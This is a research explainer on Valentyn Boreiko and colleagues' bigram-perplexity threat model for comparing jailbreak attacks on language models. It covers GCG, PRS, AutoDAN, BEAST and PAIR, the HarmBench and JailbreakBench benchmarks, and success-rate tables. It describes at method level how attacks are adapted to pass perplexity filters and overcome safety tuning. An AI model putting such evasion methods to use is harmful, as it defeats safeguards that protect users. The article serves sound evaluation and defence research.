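# Valentyn Boreiko on the fair comparison of jailbreak attacks

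## Why can published jailbreak success rates not be compared directly?

Valentyn Boreiko and four co-authors argue that researchers can fairly compare attacks on the safety training of language models only under one shared set of rules. Their proposed rules limit how unnatural the attacking text may be and count the computation every attack uses in the same unit. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) presented the argument at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They had posted a first version in October 2024 and gave a workshop talk on it that year under the title *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*.

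Boreiko is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Tübingen whose earlier work mostly concerns programs that recognise images. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for the smallest change to a photograph that makes a classifier pick another category, such as cheetah instead of cougar. These "counterfactual" pictures show which features a classifier relies on, which are sometimes the wrong ones. For the apple category "granny smith", the feature was a watermark, because of a bias in the training photographs. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) searched for such spurious features throughout ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They warned that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how a classifier will perform in use. Matthias Hein, who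 heads a research group in Tübingen, co-wrote both papers and is a co-author of six of the eight publications that the bibliography site ML Anthology lists for Boreiko.

The jailbreak paper deals with safety-tuned models. Companies that release chatbots usually make these by training a language model further so that it refuses harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing email. A jailbreak is an input, written or computed, that makes such a model answer a harmful request. An attack is a method for producing jailbreaks. Researchers who invent one try it on a list of harmful requests and publish its attack success rate, the share of requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. A judge, usually another model but sometimes a person, decides whether an answer counts as harmful and relevant to the request.

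Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wrote the success rate of an attack for a harmful request y as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

where x_1 to x_N are the texts that the attack produced, f_T(x_i) is the model's answer with a length of T tokens (the words and word fragments in which language models process text), and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Two papers can run the same attack on the same model and still disagree, because they chose different requests, a different judge or a different T. The formula also puts no restriction on the texts x_i and has no term for what it cost to find them.

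Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answer alone could shift the success rate by up to 30% when the judge matched strings. Presumably this is because such a judge searches for stock phrases of refusal, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one. They also counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in ten earlier papers on automated attacks, with few attacks in common between them. Some of those papers scored their attack with the same measure it optimises.

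### What the attack papers report

Boreiko and co-authors tested five attacks, which differ a good deal in kind:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that it appends to the request.
- PRS (prompt with random search) combines a hand-written template with a string that it finds by random trial.
- AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm.
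- BEAST extends the request token by token with beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request.

GCG and PRS are discrete optimisation attacks, which search over tokens for a string that makes the model comply. The string does not have to be something a person would write.

All five attacks have a published success rate, but the other figures reported with it differ. According to the overview by Boreiko and colleagues, the AutoDAN paper reports fluency (how far the text resembles human writing), the PAIR paper reports queries (calls to the attacked model), and the GCG paper reports the length of the jailbreak. The BEAST paper reports fluency, length and running time. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) counts queries for PRS, but leaves out those its inventors used to prepare the template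 and a good starting string.

Papers report the effort behind an attack in units that cannot be converted into one another. With its default settings, GCG tries 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries for one harmful request. Mazeika and colleagues put the time at 20 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The BEAST paper stops its attack after one minute. PAIR needs only a few dozen queries to the attacked model, but that count omits the work of the second model that rewrites the prompts.

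Suppose one attack succeeds on 80% of requests using 20 minutes of computing and a string of gibberish, and another succeeds on 30% using one minute and a readable paragraph. Which is stronger depends on how much computing time the attacker has and whether the defender screens out gibberish. A defender might use a perplexity filter, which rejects inputs that are too improbable under a language model and so tends to block gibberish but let natural text through. Comparing the attacks therefore requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do, and what defences are in place. It also requires knowing whether each attack is adaptive, meaning that its designers reworked it with knowledge of the defence it faces. A defence that stops an old attack may do much less against an adaptive one.

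### The precedent in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers met the same difficulty earlier and largely agreed on an answer. Their attacks, known as adversarial examples, are small changes to a picture that make a classifier give the wrong category. The usual threat model limits the size of the change. If δ lists the change to each colour value in the picture, its l_p size is

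‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

and an attack may use any picture inside the l_p ball of radius ε, that is, any picture whose difference from the original has size at most ε. For p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. For p = ∞ it is the largest single change.

If three grey pixels with values between 0 and 255 change by +8, −8 and +3, the l_∞ size of the change is 8 and its l_2 size is √(64 + 64 + 9), or about 11.7. A change of +9 to one pixel alone has size 9 under both measures. A limit of 8 under l_∞ therefore allows the first change but not the second, while a limit of 10 under l_2 allows only the second. So a claim that a classifier withstands attack means little without both the norm p and the limit ε. The choice of p also affects how the altered pictures look. In their work on counterfactuals, Boreiko and colleagues found that an l_2 limit spread changes across the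 background while an l_1 limit produced a few garish pixels, and they settled on p = 1.5.

A shared limit is not enough to make numbers comparable, because the people who propose a defence usually also choose and tune the attack that tests it, and a badly tuned attack makes the defence look good. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove that choice with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run with the same settings on every model. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, which moves the picture step by step towards a wrong answer and pulls it back whenever it goes beyond the limit. These versions adjust their own step size, which researchers had previously tuned by hand. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random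 search and needs only the classifier's output scores. If any of the four succeeds on a picture, that picture counts as a failure for the defence.

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 models from recent papers, not counting a few whose answers involve randomness. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It was lower than originally reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. One model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used an attack that needed much more computation. Both sets of tests used the same limit ε, so the published figures almost always overstated how well the defences worked under that limit.

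In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. It fixes which pictures are attacked and how much they may be changed. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an attack may move each colour value by at most 8 steps on the scale of 255. They excluded three kinds of defence, including those that give random answers, because such defences often defeat the standard attacks without being much harder to fool. They also expected AutoAttack to sometimes fall short, so the software raises a flag when Square Attack, which sees only the model's outputs, does clearly better than the attacks that use its gradients. This suggests that something has probably gone wrong with the gradient attacks. In the one case they flagged, running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. *VanillaBench*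 (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

Croce and colleagues caution that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, since small l_p changes may not represent all realistic attacks. Boreiko and colleagues credit the accepted threat model with significant progress but add that it "stymied" work on what they call property-based threat models, which restrict the attacking input by some property of the input instead of its distance from an original. In vision, researchers choose ε small enough that the picture still shows the same thing. A jailbreak has no original that it must resemble, and the attacker may write anything, at any length, as long as the model complies. The l_p ball therefore does not carry over to text, but researchers can still fix a limit first and then test as hard as possible within it.

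### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardised

Two benchmarks from 2024 brought part of this discipline to jailbreaks. Five of RobustBench's eight authors (Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce, Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicolas Flammarion and Vikash Sehwag) also wrote JailbreakBench, whose website runs on RobustBench code. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion also invented PRS. The University of Tübingen's *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein* page lists Croce as a former member of Hein's group and Andriushchenko as a former master's student, so people close to Boreiko were advocating applying the image precedent to language models before Boreiko's paper appeared.

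| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510, of which 110 involve images | 100, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic |
| Length of answer | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Main judge | Llama 2 13B, with extra training for the task | Llama-3-70B, with a purpose-written prompt |
| Attacks | 18 methods in one common pipeline | Submitters run their own code and hand in the jailbreaks |
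| Defences | Mainly training inside the model | Five add-ons around the model, such as filters |

Both groups also tried to prevent gaming of their benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues reserved 410 of their requests as a test set that nobody may use to tune an attack or a defence. Chao and colleagues forbid submitters to use the benchmark's judge while developing a method, and they archive the jailbreaks so that others can check them.

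Boreiko and colleagues consider HarmBench the most comprehensive benchmark and build on its code. They make several criticisms of the benchmarks, some stronger than others: the benchmarks do not account for how much the attacks differ, do not share one protocol, and evaluate each attack with its own measures and without adaptive versions.

The same attack can have very different success rates against the same model under different protocols. GCG succeeds on 31.8% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in HarmBench, but on only 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute the lower GCG figures in JailbreakBench mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Attacks can be meaningfully ranked within either benchmark because they all face the same requests and the same judge, but comparing a success rate from one benchmark with a rate from the other means very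 little.

The criticism about threat models needs some qualification, since *JailbreakBench* promises "a clearly defined threat model" and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits HarmBench with one too. JailbreakBench forbids attackers to alter the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or write the beginning of the model's answer. It also labels each submission "white box" if the attacker can see inside the model, "black box" if not, and "transfer" if the jailbreak comes from another model. These labels record what the attacker knows but hardly restrict what the attacker may do, since JailbreakBench places no constraint on an attack's settings and accepts added strings of any length. Similarly, HarmBench ranks attacks by their average success rate, which does not reflect how strange the text is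 or how long the search lasted.

JailbreakBench does report how many queries and tokens attacks use, a fact left out of the complaint. Against Llama 2, GCG used 256,000 queries and 17 million tokens per request, while PRS used 25 queries and 20,000 tokens. But Chao and colleagues give no figures for hand-written and transferred jailbreaks, because it is unclear how to count them, and the count for PRS excludes its preparation. JailbreakBench lists these figures alongside the success rate but does not disqualify attacks for exceeding a budget.

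Chao and colleagues name support for adaptive attacks as one of their benchmark's main aims, and they leave attack code unstandardised because a good attack may have to change with the defence. In their own tests of defences, however, they took jailbreaks that had worked on the unprotected model and replayed them with the defence switched on. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate against Vicuna, an open chatbot model, from 80% to 3%, while PAIR's stayed at 69%. The GCG result shows that the filter catches strings that were not designed to pass it, but not how GCG would do if it searched only among strings that the filter accepts. Chao and colleagues call this replay test possibly the simplest type of evaluation and point out that it gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

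Chao and colleagues deliberately left the rules open because they considered the field too young to restrict submissions to particular threat models. They planned to revise the benchmark as the "rules of the game" became better established.

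## How does the proposed threat model decide which attacks count?

Boreiko and colleagues proposed one such rule: a jailbreak counts only if it is close enough to ordinary text to pass a fixed filter. The filter relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For each token, a language model computes a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text x with t tokens is

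PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

where p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) is the probability of the i-th token given the earlier ones. This is the same as one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If every token in a text has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Natural text scores low and gibberish scores high.

### Two perplexity filters from 2023

Researchers tried perplexity as a defence within weeks of GCG's publication. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored about 1,400 GCG prompts with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The only ones below 200 still ended in the twenty exclamation marks from which GCG starts its search, and Alon and Kamfonas did not count those as real attacks. Some of them scored below 18, presumably because repetition is easy to predict,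 so a low score does not guarantee that a person would write the text.

Alon and Kamfonas also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Some had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks did, so a perplexity threshold that caught the attacks would flag these prompts too. Many of them were very short, and scores also rose with code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English. They therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. GCG's suffix makes its prompts long, so high perplexity is much more suspicious in a long prompt than in a short one.

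The classifier greatly reduced the false alarms and caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test data. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern when attackers hide instructions in emails that Google's model reads. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish but poorly against one that produces readable text.

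In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) computed perplexity with the attacked model itself, which is called self-perplexity. Their co-author Jonas Geiping later co-wrote the paper with Boreiko. Their plain filter scores the whole prompt. Their windowed filter splits the prompt into stretches of 10 tokens and rejects it if any stretch's perplexity is too high, which makes it harder to hide a short burst of gibberish in a long natural text. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard list, so that all of these requests would pass when no attack had been added.

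Both filters stopped nearly every GCG prompt on all five models that Jain and colleagues tested. On average, the plain filter let through 94% of ordinary text and the windowed one 91%. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one ordinary query in ten untenable for a service, but thought a filter could still be useful for passing suspicious prompts on to other defences.

They then tried an adaptive attack. GCG normally minimises a loss L_target, which is low when the model is likely to start complying. Jain and colleagues replaced it with

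(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

where L_ppl is low when the added string has low perplexity, and α sets how much this matters. At α = 0.1 the attack almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% of the attempts passed the windowed one. At higher values of α the strings stopped working as jailbreaks. The attacker could do somewhat better with a shorter string. With 10 tokens instead of 20, the attack succeeded more often (52% against 32%) and also passed the windowed filter more often (32% against 17%).

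Jain and colleagues were surprised by how well the filter worked, since a comparable defence for images would have been broken quickly. They attributed this to the weakness of the available methods for searching over text and left open whether better ones would succeed. Their use of a weighted sum to adapt the attack may also have contributed, because it only encourages lower perplexity, while the filter sets a hard limit. The search can therefore end just above the threshold or waste effort on making a string more natural than it needs to be. Boreiko and colleagues instead have the attack discard every candidate that fails the filter and continue with the rest.

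### From neural networks to counts of token pairs

Boreiko and colleagues kept a windowed filter but replaced the neural network that computes perplexity. They object that neural perplexity scores differ between models, cannot be interpreted, can themselves be attacked and take a lot of computation.

Differences between models are a serious problem for setting a common limit. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes that papers on attacks typically compute perplexity with the model under attack, while papers on defences more often use one strong model throughout. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the windowed filter let through 84% of ordinary prompts when it used the model Guanaco and 98% when it used ChatGLM. If each model supplied its own filter, the same string could be allowed against one model and forbidden against another.

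Neural scores are hard to interpret because each probability depends on all the preceding text and on billions of learned parameters. They are also open to attack because an attacker can search for strings that the network wrongly scores as natural, as with pictures that fool a classifier. The results of Jain and colleagues only partly support this second claim, because their adaptive attack easily got past the plain filter but had much more difficulty with the windowed one.

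Whether the objection about computation holds depends on who runs the filter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that a perplexity filter might add no computation for a company that already runs the model, because the model computes the necessary probabilities anyway. But an attacker who tests hundreds of thousands of candidates has to run the network even on those the filter rejects.

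Boreiko and colleagues use a bigram model instead, which predicts each token only from the one before it. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in about 1 trillion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of web pages, code, Reddit posts, books and other text. Let C(a) be the number of times that token a occurs, and C(ab) the number of times that token b comes directly after it. The obvious estimate of the probability of b after a is C(ab)/C(a). But a pair that never occurs would then have probability zero and infinite perplexity, so a single unusual pair would be enough to reject any text. Add-one smoothing avoids this by pretending that every possible pair occurred once more than it did:

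P(b | a) = (C(ab) + 1) / (C(a) + V)

Here V is the number of different tokens in the vocabulary, which is 32,000 for Llama 2. A pair that never occurs in the corpus then has a probability of about 1 in a billion if its first token occurs a billion times, but about 1 in 132,000 if its first token occurs only 100,000 times. An unseen pair is less surprising when it begins with a rare token, because the corpus contains less evidence about what normally follows it.

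The filter looks at windows of 8 tokens, each of which contains 7 pairs. The perplexity of a window w_1 to w_8 is

PPL(w) = ( 1 / [ P(w_2 | w_1) · P(w_3 | w_2) · … · P(w_8 | w_7) ] )^(1/7)

The window slides along the text, and the text passes only if no window scores above 38,276, so surrounding a strange passage with natural text does not help it pass. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of natural text passes. It works like the radius ε of an l_p ball, but it comes from data on ordinary text instead of a judgement about how much a picture may change.

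Boreiko and colleagues also considered models with larger N, which predict each token from the N − 1 tokens before it. Language models usually improve with more context, but N = 2, which uses only one token of context, worked best as a filter, probably because the counts become too sparse at larger N. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 1 billion possible pairs, so a trillion tokens provide about 1,000 examples of each on average. It has about 33 trillion possible triples, far more than there are tokens in the corpus. Many triples in ordinary new text will therefore have a count of zero, and smoothing gives them probabilities much like those of gibberish. To let 99.9% of natural text through, the threshold would have to be so high that a lot of gibberish would pass too.

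To see how strict the limit is, suppose that each common pair has a probability of 10^−3 and each rare pair has a probability of 10^−8.

| Pairs in the window | Product of the probabilities | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 common, 2 rare | 10^−31 | 10^(31/7), about 27,000 | Passes |
| 4 common, 3 rare | 10^−36 | 10^(36/7), about 139,000 | Fails |

So an attacker can use two very strange pairs in any stretch of eight tokens, but not three. This limit is lenient, and a string can pass without being readable, since the bigram model can't detect whether a series of ordinary pairs forms a sentence. The filter is crude but easy to inspect, because anyone can see which pairs caused a rejection and look up how often they occur in each part of Dolma.

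### The remaining rules

Under the 2025 definition, a text counts as a jailbreak if it passes the filter and a judge finds the model's answer harmful and relevant to the request. The attacker may send only one message and may not change the system prompt, which tells the model to behave safely.

The threat model allows the attacker white-box access, including access to the model's parameters and gradients. Jain and colleagues considered this too demanding and called white-box robustness only an "aspirational goal". They argued that companies keep the parameters of models such as ChatGPT secret, and that someone who has a model's parameters can train away its refusals and doesn't need a jailbreak. This is a good reason to doubt that white-box attackers are typical, but it matters less when comparing attacks, because banning white-box access would exclude GCG altogether.

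### How the threat model counts computation

Jain and colleagues had also proposed to limit attackers by their computation. They saw little value in requiring attacks to be inconspicuous, because people do not normally check what users type into a language model, though their own experiments showed that an automatic filter can. Their budget was 513,000 model evaluations, the number used in the original work on GCG. But an evaluation takes more computation when the model is larger or the prompt is longer.

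Boreiko and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer carries out. A forward pass, in which a model processes a text, takes approximately

2 × parameters × tokens

A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass, which computes the gradients that GCG needs, takes twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass.

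For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 200 tokens, a forward pass takes 2 × 7×10^9 × 200 = 2.8×10^12 FLOPs. With its default settings, GCG tests 512 candidates in each step and computes gradients with one forward and one backward pass, which together take as much compute as three forward passes. Its 500 steps therefore take about 500 × 515 × 2.8×10^12, or 7.2×10^17 FLOPs for one harmful request. Against a model with 70 billion parameters, the same search would take ten times as many FLOPs but the same number of queries. The formula also counts the FLOPs used by PAIR's second model.

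The role of the FLOP count changed between the two versions of the paper. In October 2024, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* constrained both perplexity and computation, requiring a jailbreak to use less than 10^19 FLOPs. The 2025 definition limits only perplexity, and Boreiko and colleagues report FLOPs alongside the success rate.

In the example above, GCG would have stayed within the old limit even against the larger model. But a method that needs 10^20 FLOPs to find a jailbreak would fail under the 2024 rules and succeed under the 2025 rules. The success rate alone is therefore a weaker measure of how practical an attack is than it used to be.

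### The test against self-perplexity

Boreiko and colleagues compared their bigram filter with a self-perplexity filter on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 50 harmful requests and at most 10,000 search steps. The attack succeeded on 90% of the requests without a filter and on 62% with either filter. But the median compute was 5.17×10^16 FLOPs under the bigram filter and 2.34×10^17 under self-perplexity, about 4.5 times as much.

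Much of this difference probably comes from rejected candidates. The attack used rejection sampling, drawing candidate strings and discarding any that failed the filter. Looking up a few bigram counts takes almost no compute, whereas computing self-perplexity requires a forward pass through the attacked model.

Self-perplexity may seem to hide a model's weakness by making the attack use more compute. The attack eventually succeeds just as often, so an evaluator who stopped it early, at 10^17 FLOPs for example, could find a lower success rate under self-perplexity and conclude that the model was safer. Jain and colleagues describe something similar with image classifiers, where some defences stalled the search for adversarial examples without removing them, and attackers got through once they changed their search method.

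The experiment is rather small to support this. A rate of 62% is 31 of the 50 requests, so the test could miss a difference of ten percentage points between the two filters. The limit of 10,000 steps may also have stopped some attacks that would have succeeded later.

A better attack could also reduce the extra computation. Boreiko and colleagues did not use KV-caching, which stores a model's intermediate results for the unchanged beginning of a text so that the next run can reuse them. They also tried only rejection sampling. An attack that steered towards low self-perplexity, as in the experiments of Jain and colleagues, might waste fewer candidates. If a better attack removed most of the extra computation, this would strengthen the suspicion that self-perplexity had only made the model look safer.

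On the other hand, making attacks require more computation is a form of defence. Jain and colleagues estimate that attacks such as GCG need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, and they argue that a defence which "dramatically increases this budget is of value". An increase by a factor of 4.5 is hardly dramatic. At the peak speed of an A100 processor, about 312 trillion operations per second, the median attack would take roughly 3 minutes under the bigram filter and 12 minutes under self-perplexity. Actual speeds are lower, but few determined attackers would give up over a difference of this size.

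Even so, a company choosing between the two filters on these figures would have no reason to prefer the bigram one, unless it caused fewer false alarms or was cheaper to run. The attack succeeds equally often against both, and it needs somewhat more compute against self-perplexity. The result better supports using the bigram filter to compare attacks, because with self-perplexity, part of the compute measured for an attack comes from running the filter, and that part grows with the size of the attacked model.

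## What happens to the ranking of attacks under the shared rules?

If researchers first adapt each attack to the bigram filter, the five attacks rank in the same order with the filter as without it. Without that adaptation, the two strongest attacks drop to the bottom.

Boreiko and colleagues tested GCG, PRS, AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, against ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Six are from Meta's Llama family, two are from Google's Gemma family, and the other two are Starling and Vicuna. The researchers left out HarmBench's copyright requests because the answers are not inherently harmful. HarmBench's judge graded the answers, and every model received Llama 2's system prompt. The researchers dropped a sixth attack, COLD, because it failed against every model except Vicuna once the system prompt and the usual chat format were in place.

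All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable systems have since replaced them. The success rates are therefore useful for judging this method of comparing attacks, but not the safety of current systems.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | about 13% | about 13% | about 13% |
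| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

These are average success rates over the ten models. For GCG in the middle column, the paper prints an average of 0.09, but its figures for the individual models average 0.009, or about 1%.

The middle column mostly measures whether an attack's inventors cared about readability. PRS and GCG usually produce gibberish, while the other three attacks aim for fairly natural text and so lose little to the filter. PRS looks harmless and AutoDAN strongest in that column alone, but the inventors of PRS never designed it to pass such a filter.

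An attacker who knew about the filter would change the attack, so Boreiko and colleagues redesigned all five attacks to stay within its limit. They tried several versions of each and reported the best. PRS and GCG still did slightly worse than without the filter, and PRS needed more computation. In one example against Llama 2 7B (the version with 7 billion parameters), the adapted PRS attack used 60 times as many FLOPs as the original.

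Other defences have failed in the same way. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests.

### How well the headline claims hold up

Boreiko and colleagues conclude in their abstract that discrete optimisation attacks "significantly outperform recent LLM-based attacks". This is clearly true of PRS, which also benefits from a ready-made template, but much less clear for GCG, whose adapted version beats AutoDAN by only five percentage points on average. Adapted AutoDAN did better than adapted GCG on Gemma2 2B (50% against 30%), Starling (64% against 56%) and, by one point, Gemma 7B. On Llama 3.2 1B, adapted GCG scored 0%, lower than every other attack. The experiment therefore shows that PRS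 is far ahead, but not that discrete optimisation attacks are generally better.

The abstract's other main claim is that attacks succeed less often against modern safety-tuned models than earlier papers reported. HarmBench is a good check on this because Mazeika and colleagues used the same 300 requests, along with the copyright ones. The first column of figures below combines their results for these 300.

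| Attack and model | HarmBench | Boreiko and colleagues, no filter | Boreiko and colleagues, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Llama 2 7B | 42% | 36% | 24% |
| GCG, Vicuna 13B | 87% | 70% | 60% |
| GCG, Starling 7B | 86% | 61% | 56% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna 13B | 84% | 67% | 55% |
| AutoDAN, Starling 7B | 96% | 69% | 64% |

The rates are lower, but for Vicuna and Starling most of the drop occurred before the filter was applied. The system prompt is a likely cause. Boreiko and colleagues gave all the models Llama 2's prompt because it was the only one in HarmBench with safety precautions, so Vicuna and Starling had safety instructions they had lacked in HarmBench. This would also explain why the drop before filtering was smallest for Llama 2.

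The claim is also misleading about the strongest attack, adapted PRS, which succeeded on at least 80% of the requests against eight of the ten models. A defender has to worry about the best available attack, even if the other four attacks have low average success rates.

Newer Llama models were not consistently safer. Adapted PRS succeeded on 63% of requests against Llama 2 7B and 96% against the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Between the same two models, GCG's success rate fell from 24% to 7% when adapted and from 36% to 10% without the filter. Attackers can choose their method, so the PRS result matters more, and testing only GCG would make Llama seem to have become much safer. AutoAttack applies the same reasoning to image classifiers.

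Even the PRS result depends on how the researchers ran the attack. In the 2024 version, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, adapted PRS averaged only 42% on the same ten models, about half the later figure. It also succeeded less often against Llama 3.1 8B (28%) than against Llama 2 7B (37%), which makes Llama 3.1 look safer, but the later version reverses that order. GCG has the same averages in both versions, which suggests that the requests, the judge and the filter stayed the same and that the researchers found a better way to run PRS. The shared rules limit the text an attack may submit, but the measured success rate is still only a lower bound on what the attack could achieve with better tuning.

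### Different rankings in later evaluations

Two evaluations from 2026 used other rules, without a perplexity filter, and produced different rankings. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks that need no access to a model's parameters, and gave each the same number of calls to the attacked model. The ranking changed with that number. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which has a second language model refine its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls. Best-of-N, which keeps trying random variations of a prompt, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96% and TAP 91.5%.

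Against Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR succeeded on 79.5% of requests in the evaluation by He and colleagues, but on only 4% in the earlier experiment by Boreiko and colleagues. AutoDAN's success rates were 29.5% and 2%, respectively. He and colleagues used a different judge and counted a request as broken if any of up to 100 answers was harmful. Boreiko and colleagues allowed PAIR at most 60 attempts per request and used a different model to write PAIR's prompts. These differences are large enough to affect the ranking. Averaged over all the models in each evaluation, PAIR was far ahead of AutoDAN for He and colleagues (61% against 28%), but somewhat behind it for Boreiko and colleagues.

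Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG and PAIR by the FLOPs they used. PAIR did at least as well as GCG on all nine models tested with both attacks, and usually needed much less computation. To succeed on half of the HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5 7B, for example, PAIR needed about 4×10^13 FLOPs and GCG about 4×10^14. However, Ehghaghi and colleagues let GCG try only 1,280 candidates (10 steps of 128 each), compared with 256,000 under its default settings, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict Boreiko and colleagues, who found GCG stronger. It shows that PAIR is the better choice for an attacker with little computation, but not that PAIR would beat a full run of GCG.

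### A stricter threshold

The standard threshold is lenient, passing 99.9% of natural text, so Boreiko and colleagues tightened it in steps and reran the adapted attacks on Llama 2 7B. When the filter passed 95% of natural text, PRS struggled to succeed on more than 25% of requests, compared with 63% in the main experiment. This test used only 50 requests and three random seeds, so the exact figure is uncertain. In the 2024 version, a pass rate of 99% was enough to limit PRS to the same 25%. As the attack improved, the filter had to be stricter to have the same effect, and a better attack might require an even stricter filter.

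The stricter filter also causes many more false alarms. With a 95% pass rate, it rejects one ordinary text in 20 instead of one in 1,000. A service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would turn away 50,000 instead of 1,000. Jain and colleagues had considered losing one ordinary query in ten untenable, and one in 20 is not much better.

Long documents could fail even more often. Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold on separate stretches of 8 tokens, but a text fails if any stretch in it exceeds the threshold. In their check of the standard threshold on everyday instructions averaging 30 tokens, 99.9% also passed. A document of 1,000 tokens contains 993 overlapping stretches. If it resembled the text used to set the threshold, on average about one stretch would exceed the standard threshold, and about 50 would exceed the 95% threshold. Unusual stretches tend to cluster, so many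 long documents would still pass, but the reported pass rate probably does not hold for them.

Attack strings that rarely work on Llama 2 can still work on other models. Boreiko and colleagues tried the strings from this test on several GPT models and two versions of Llama 3.1 405B, where the strings worked surprisingly often given their low success rate on Llama 2. They did worst against Meta's own safety-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B.

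### What the bigram counts reveal

Boreiko and colleagues also used the filter's counts to examine the jailbreaks. The original PRS strings against Llama 2 7B relied heavily on bigrams (token pairs) that never occur in Dolma, while the adapted strings rarely used any. Adaptation lowered the median bigram perplexity from about 32 million to 29,810, not far below the limit of 38,276, but the strings still look like gibberish to a human reader.

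The researchers then traced the bigrams to the parts of Dolma where they are most common. Against Llama 3 8B, adapted GCG used disproportionately many bigrams from program code, and adapted PRS used disproportionately many from Reddit and Project Gutenberg's old books. Against Vicuna, PRS reused the same few bigrams for almost every request. The researchers attribute this to Vicuna being so easy to break that the attack hardly had to search.

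Boreiko and coauthors conclude that effective attacks "exploit and abuse infrequent bigrams". The counts show that successful jailbreaks contain rare bigrams, but they don't show that this rarity makes the jailbreaks work. Most of the billion possible bigrams are rare or absent in ordinary text, so a string of randomly chosen tokens would contain many rare bigrams whether or not it worked. A better test would compare successful strings with equally improbable ones that failed.

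The 2024 version contains one piece of evidence that rarity can matter, though there rare tokens seem to have hurt the attack. With the filter, PRS's success rate rose from 49% to 56% against Llama 3 8B and from 16% to 28% against Llama 3.1 8B. Boreiko and colleagues speculate that Meta had trained these models on examples of attacks, and that the models had learned to treat rare tokens as a sign of a harmful request. The filter would have helped PRS by forcing it to use more common tokens. Rare tokens would then be a spurious feature, like the watermark that a classifier associated with Granny Smith apples in Boreiko's earlier research.

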